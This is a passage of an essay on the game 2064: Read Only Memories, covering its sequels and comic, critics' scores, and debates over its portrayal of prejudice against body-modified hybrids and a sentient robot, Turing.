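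The player can't say much of this. Jason Faulkner, in Shacknews's *2064: Read Only Memories Review* (2017), complained that players never get a chance to question the ethics of creating a new race of sentient creatures. He thought the game approves of players who like the idea and portrays anyone who dislikes it as "a monster". He doesn't mention the option to do nothing, which is at least a way of saying no. But he is right that the player needs more than a yes or a no. For example, players seem to have no way to propose waiting, or waking a few ROMs first to see how they fare.

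### Life after the upload

Smith complained that the game stops too soon. She thought the consequences of the decision needed more attention than the decision itself. She expected her own good ending to lead to more fighting, and wrote that "2065 will probably be harder to cope with than 2064".

She was reviewing the original release, before MidBoss added an epilogue that partly answers the question. In it, the newly sapient ROMs look to Turing as a kind of messiah. Turing doesn't know how to lead them, finds the role overwhelming and spends the epilogue trying to get some time off. The journalist and Turing, possibly with TOMCAT and Jess, also set out to win rights and autonomy for the ROMs. But the epilogue covers a Christmas spent catching up with friends, which is too early to show whether the effort succeeds.

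IDW Publishing's comic series from 2019 and 2020 is set in Santa Cruz in 2067, according to Goomba Stomp's *'Read Only Memories' Comic is Well Worth Reading*. MidBoss treats All Good Things as the true ending, and Turing is alive in the comic. A newly sapient robot named Hedy asks Lexi, now a private investigator, to find her missing human lover. Deogracias's *Check out a preview of Read Only Memories Issue 1 today* describes the new minds as still struggling to find a place in society.

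Comic Crusaders' *Read Only Memories #2* describes how Lexi at first mocks Hedy for loving a human and only later understands how deep the feeling is. Lexi helped with the break-in that made ROMs sapient, yet more than two years later she still needs convincing that one of them can be in love. In a two-page story in the first issue, a robot packs up an apartment after a friend's death. Omnicomic's *Read Only Memories #1 (@IDWPublishing)* (2019) finds both loneliness and despair in the story. The upload gave ROMs freedom but also the capacity for grief, which Turing had already experienced.

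The 2024 sequel, *Neurodiver*, is mostly about a psychic who works for a corporation that manages psychics, entering people's memories to repair them. Turing, TOMCAT, Jess and Lexi all return, and Erin McAllister, in GameGrin's *Read Only Memories: Neurodiver Review* (2024), thought the characters she had met in the first game seemed to have grown and become happier. The psychic's bodyguard, GATE, is a woman who essentially lives in a robot body, much as Dekker did, but the psychic has a crush on her and tries to work up the courage to invite her over for the evening.

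## How did critics judge the game and its picture of prejudice?

Most critics liked the game. Metacritic, a site that averages reviews, gives it 80 out of 100 on PC, 76 on the PlayStation 4, 74 on the Switch and 71 on the Xbox One. OpenCritic, a similar site, gives it an average of 77 and reports that 62 percent of critics recommend it. Individual scores vary widely, with God is a Geek giving the game 9 out of 10, GameSpot 8, Shacknews 5 and Cubed3 3. The console versions scored lower than the original even though they came with voice acting. Problems with the ports may be part of the reason. Heather Alexandra, who reviewed the PlayStation 4 version for Kotaku Australia, found that clicks sometimes did nothing and that part of the display once vanished in the middle of a puzzle.

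The 2017 edition was nominated for best writing at the 2018 Webby Awards, which honor work on the internet. Cliqist reported that the game had sold about 250,000 copies "since its launch earlier this year", but the game first went on sale in October 2015, so the figure could cover the 2017 edition alone or both editions. A search found no scholarly study of the game and no mention of it in public debate about AI.

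Critics argued most about the hybrids, who face most of the prejudice in Neo-San Francisco.

### Why the prejudice falls on hybrids

Nobody in the game's city minds who is gay or transgender. RPGFan's reviewer, a gay man who wished he had had such a game when he was young, wrote that in it "queer identity is simply identity". Carly Smith wrote in Women Write About Comics that fiction about LGBTQ people often concentrates on their pain, and she was glad that this game presented queer characters unapologetically. Katherine Cross, in Boing Boing's *read only memories is a quest* (2015), thought MidBoss simply portrayed queer people's humanity rather than arguing for it.

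The hostility has moved to people with altered bodies. The one the player gets to know best is Jess, an attorney with cat ears and fur. People tend to make wrong assumptions about her because of these features. A student writing in July 2026 for the course site Mechanics of Magic points out that the game's hybrids have varied jobs, loyalties and temperaments, while the Human Revolution treats an altered body as proof that someone is less human.

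The movement also pickets the clinics where hybrids go for gene therapy. Smith compares these protests to attacks on Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organization that provides abortions, and on health care for transgender people. Cross sees opposition to abortion and hostility to transgender people merged into a single reactionary movement. The comparison works well because, in the game as in real life, people want a treatment for their own bodies and strangers gather outside to object. GameSpot's reviewer takes hybrids as a metaphor for anyone who modifies their body, including people who need to change how they look to feel comfortable in their bodies.

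The hybrids also prepare the player to accept Turing. The Human Revolution opposes hybrids and thinking machines because both threaten its idea of what a human is. A player who has decided that Jess's fur has no bearing on her rights can't easily deny Turing rights for being a machine. GameSpot's reviewer makes a similar point, claiming that anyone who can relate to Turing can relate to anybody and noting that people often commit atrocities against a group after dismissing its members as less than human.

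Jess and Turing are less alike than this suggests, though. Jess was born human, so even someone who dislikes hybrids has no particular reason to doubt that she has feelings. A skeptic's first doubt about a robot would be whether it has feelings at all. Comparing Turing to the hybrids helps answer the objection that Turing has the wrong kind of body, but not the objection that Turing might have no mind.

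### Too many groups in one metaphor?

Alexandra thought the hybrids represented too many things at once: transgender people's anxieties about their bodies, the systemic problems people of color face, and the persecution of gay people. She called this "a mixed metaphor" that often makes the game's treatment of discrimination incoherent, and preferred the game as a drama about its characters.

Comparing the groups makes her point clearer. Transgender people may need a clinic's help, but nobody needs one to be gay or Black. Some hybrids chose their new traits, so their opponents can argue that they brought the trouble on themselves. That is a poor argument, but answering it does little for people who didn't choose their traits.

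Emily Short, a writer of interactive fiction, reached nearly the opposite conclusion on her blog. She is sometimes disappointed by fiction that is little more than a political statement, and wonders why anyone would bother with the story. She thought MidBoss had worked out its world carefully enough to avoid this problem.

The hybrids don't match any real group because they have their own history, with medical uses, side effects and laws, and both critics may be reacting to this. It is a strength for someone who wants an invented world but a problem for someone who wants to understand discrimination. Conn meant the hybrids to teach players something, so it seems fair for Alexandra to judge them as a lesson, even if Short was right to enjoy them as fiction.

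In the game, a law passed before the story begins limits which animal traits people can acquire and bars certain types of hybrids from reproducing, although people can freeze their eggs or sperm before treatment. In his Shacknews review, Jason Faulkner complained that the player has to side with the hybrids, and accept that people should be free to have venom glands implanted, without ever learning why the law was passed "other than classic bigotry".

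The student at Mechanics of Magic worries that making hybrids so physically different could suggest that difference itself causes discrimination. The student thinks institutions manufacture differences between people and use them to distribute power. Faulkner's review makes this worry seem realistic. Venom glands might hurt a bystander, so even a person without prejudice could want rules about them, whereas being gay or transgender poses no comparable danger. Giving the hybrids' opponents a real concern makes the game's world more interesting, but it also makes it a worse guide to prejudice that has no such basis.

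### What the player can do about it

The same student also objects that players mostly hear about discrimination in conversation and that it rarely changes what they can do. The student contrasts this with *Cyberpunk 2077*, a much bigger game in which wealth and security visibly affect where the player can go, and suggests letting some places treat Turing or hybrids differently and letting the player challenge this with evidence, relationships or public reporting. This is a good idea, particularly because the main character is a journalist.

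The protagonist is always an unaltered human, which makes prejudice against hybrids harder to portray. When a fan asked on Reddit why the player couldn't be a hybrid, MidBoss gave an answer that Cliqist later printed. The team would have had to decide which traits to offer and how each one affected the play and the story, and characters such as Jess wouldn't have "worked". That is reasonable for a small studio, but it means that discrimination against hybrids always happens to somebody else. A player who is never turned away from anywhere has to rely on other characters to describe how it feels.

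One scene does put the player in the wrong. The journalist has to find TOMCAT, whom they have never met, in a busy bar where Jess is sitting. If the player asks Jess whether she is TOMCAT, she gets furious. Cubed3's reviewer resented this, took it as a sign that the game judges its players' views, and wrote that "being called a bigot is never entertaining". Another student on Mechanics of Magic made the same mistake and called it the most memorable moment of its kind, because it exposed an assumption the student hadn't noticed making.

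It is possible to sympathize with both the player and Jess. A player sent to find a hacker nicknamed Red would probably start with the person who has red hair, and would mean nothing by it. But Jess doesn't know what the player is thinking, and she has presumably heard many remarks about cats. The scene shows that people can insult someone without meaning to, which is difficult to convey by having a character explain it. It also risks losing players who feel tricked, as Cubed3's reviewer did.

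Jess may refuse to help with the break-in if the player has been rude, but the way the city's institutions treat hybrids has no comparable consequence for the player.

### Is the game preachy?

Cubed3's reviewer accused the game of pandering to "a very specific audience". Faulkner made the same complaint at greater length, writing that Turing belittles the player from their first meeting and that TOMCAT and Jess are quick to explain why every decision is wrong. The player never gets to choose a side. Faulkner ended up playing a journalist who was selfless "to the point of insanity", because the other characters scolded him for anything else. He thought the game would suit people who already agreed with all of it.

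The Escapist's reviewer wrote that the game "goes out of its way to not be preachy" and never reduces a character to one piece of their identity. PopMatters' *The Bubblegum Noir of ‘Read Only Memories’* likewise describes the game's inclusivity as understated, and says players notice it only because it is everywhere.

The critics probably split because they had different parts of the game in mind. MidBoss's rewriting doesn't explain the disagreement, since both the original game and the 2017 edition received both verdicts. The Escapist and PopMatters mostly described the gay and transgender characters, whose identities nobody in the city debates. Faulkner said he was fine with an inclusive game, and Cubed3's main example of being judged involves a cat hybrid. The characters do argue openly about hybrids and robots, often with the player. Even GameSpot's very favorable review calls the theme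 of universal humanity "strident".

Faulkner overstates when he says the player can't learn the other side's reasons. Members of the Human Revolution do explain themselves. According to Indie Game Reviewer, they claim that the new technology has diluted the strength and purity of the human species. That is a weak reason. Someone could defend the law on hybrids by citing public safety or the health of their children, but Faulkner evidently didn't find anyone who argued this well. A stronger opponent would have made the player's agreement with Jess mean more.

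Conn had kept the politics understated on purpose. He told Dimopoulos that gamers would have rejected a heavy-handed game "across the board". Queer players already know the struggle, he said, so spelling it out would have insulted them and put off most other people. He wanted players to be able to start the game without thinking of it as political or gay, and perhaps come away with something to discuss with friends. In the Reddit session that Cliqist reported, MidBoss likewise said it would rather show a diverse cast and ask "wouldn't this be better?" than tell people what is good and bad.

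This seems to have worked quite well for the queer characters. It worked less well for the hybrids, who were supposed to make the point indirectly but provoked much of the irritation Conn was trying to avoid.

### A very polite noir

PopMatters' reviewer objected instead that the game is too nice. Noir is crime fiction about corrupt places, in which the detective usually gets information by making trouble and often gets hurt. In Neo-San Francisco, the journalist mostly asks questions and thanks people for the answers. A thug guarding a door lets the journalist and Turing through after they help him write a Christmas love rap. When they look for dirt on a shady news anchor, the worst they find is that he made a rude gesture at a box of kittens before adopting one. Near the end, the journalist asks friends to start a riot, and Turing asks them to keep the violence down.

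Some of this is funny, and the reviewer calls the wish to avoid fearmongering and negative stereotypes admirable, but the tone clashes with the murders in the story. Soon after a killing spree left four witnesses dead, the reviewer was arguing with a barista over a signed anime poster. Rude replies felt so out of place that the reviewer couldn't imagine anyone choosing them naturally.

Even the game's bigots are polite. The protesters outside the clinic may regard hybrids as inhuman, but they protest quietly. This portrayal has some merit, because courteous people can support cruel laws, and a player who expects every bigot to yell might fail to recognize one who doesn't. But the politeness is disturbing only if the player can see the harm behind it. Players who mostly hear about discrimination secondhand may remember the Human Revolution as a mild nuisance.

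Cross was less troubled by the bright surface. She thought it was there for the characters, who can hope for things despite the city's dangers. One of the developers described the setting as "cyberpunk, but not dystopian", according to Indie Game Reviewer, which considered the game a complete success by that standard. MidBoss clearly meant the story to be hopeful, but PopMatters is probably right that this took away some of the tension. Conn told Dimopoulos that the team may have "played things a bit safe" with some characters and plot devices because so many people were watching the launch.

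### Writing, puzzles and art

The most common complaint about the game's craft was that it had too much dialogue. Short found the dialogue charming but badly in need of an edit, and she found it easier to be patient once she treated the game as partly a visual novel. The blocky lettering made the problem worse, causing Short mild discomfort, straining Smith's eyes and giving RPGFan's reviewer headaches that ended more than one session.

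Short also found the twists familiar and some of the errands hard to believe. In one, a character insists on a particular object, and the journalist, who lives in a huge city and has a rich backer, still has to bargain for a single copy guarded by somebody bad-tempered. Indie Game Reviewer called the plot clichéd but entertaining, and wanted more time with the characters and more influence over events. The second student at Mechanics of Magic found the story almost entirely linear, since choosing between two leads only decides which scene comes first. The student compared playing it to reading a good book.

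Alexandra's least favorite part was Dekker's pursuit of the journalist near the end. It is one of the few places where the player can be hurt and lose, and losing means replaying the whole sequence, including its long speeches. She called it one of the worst enemy encounters in recent memory, but thought the final conversation with Turing made up for it.

Turing was the most popular part of the game. Indie Game Reviewer thought they stole the show, and RPGFan called them perhaps the game's most authentically emotional character. Although Faulkner couldn't stand them, he thought the story would have been better with Turing as the playable character, because players could have learned about the city along with a newly sentient being. That might have solved some of his problems with the silent journalist, but it would also have removed the question of how a human treats Turing. He liked the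 soft pastel colors and the 1990s Japanese look of the characters, and recommended the game to cyberpunk fans for the nostalgia and the artwork.
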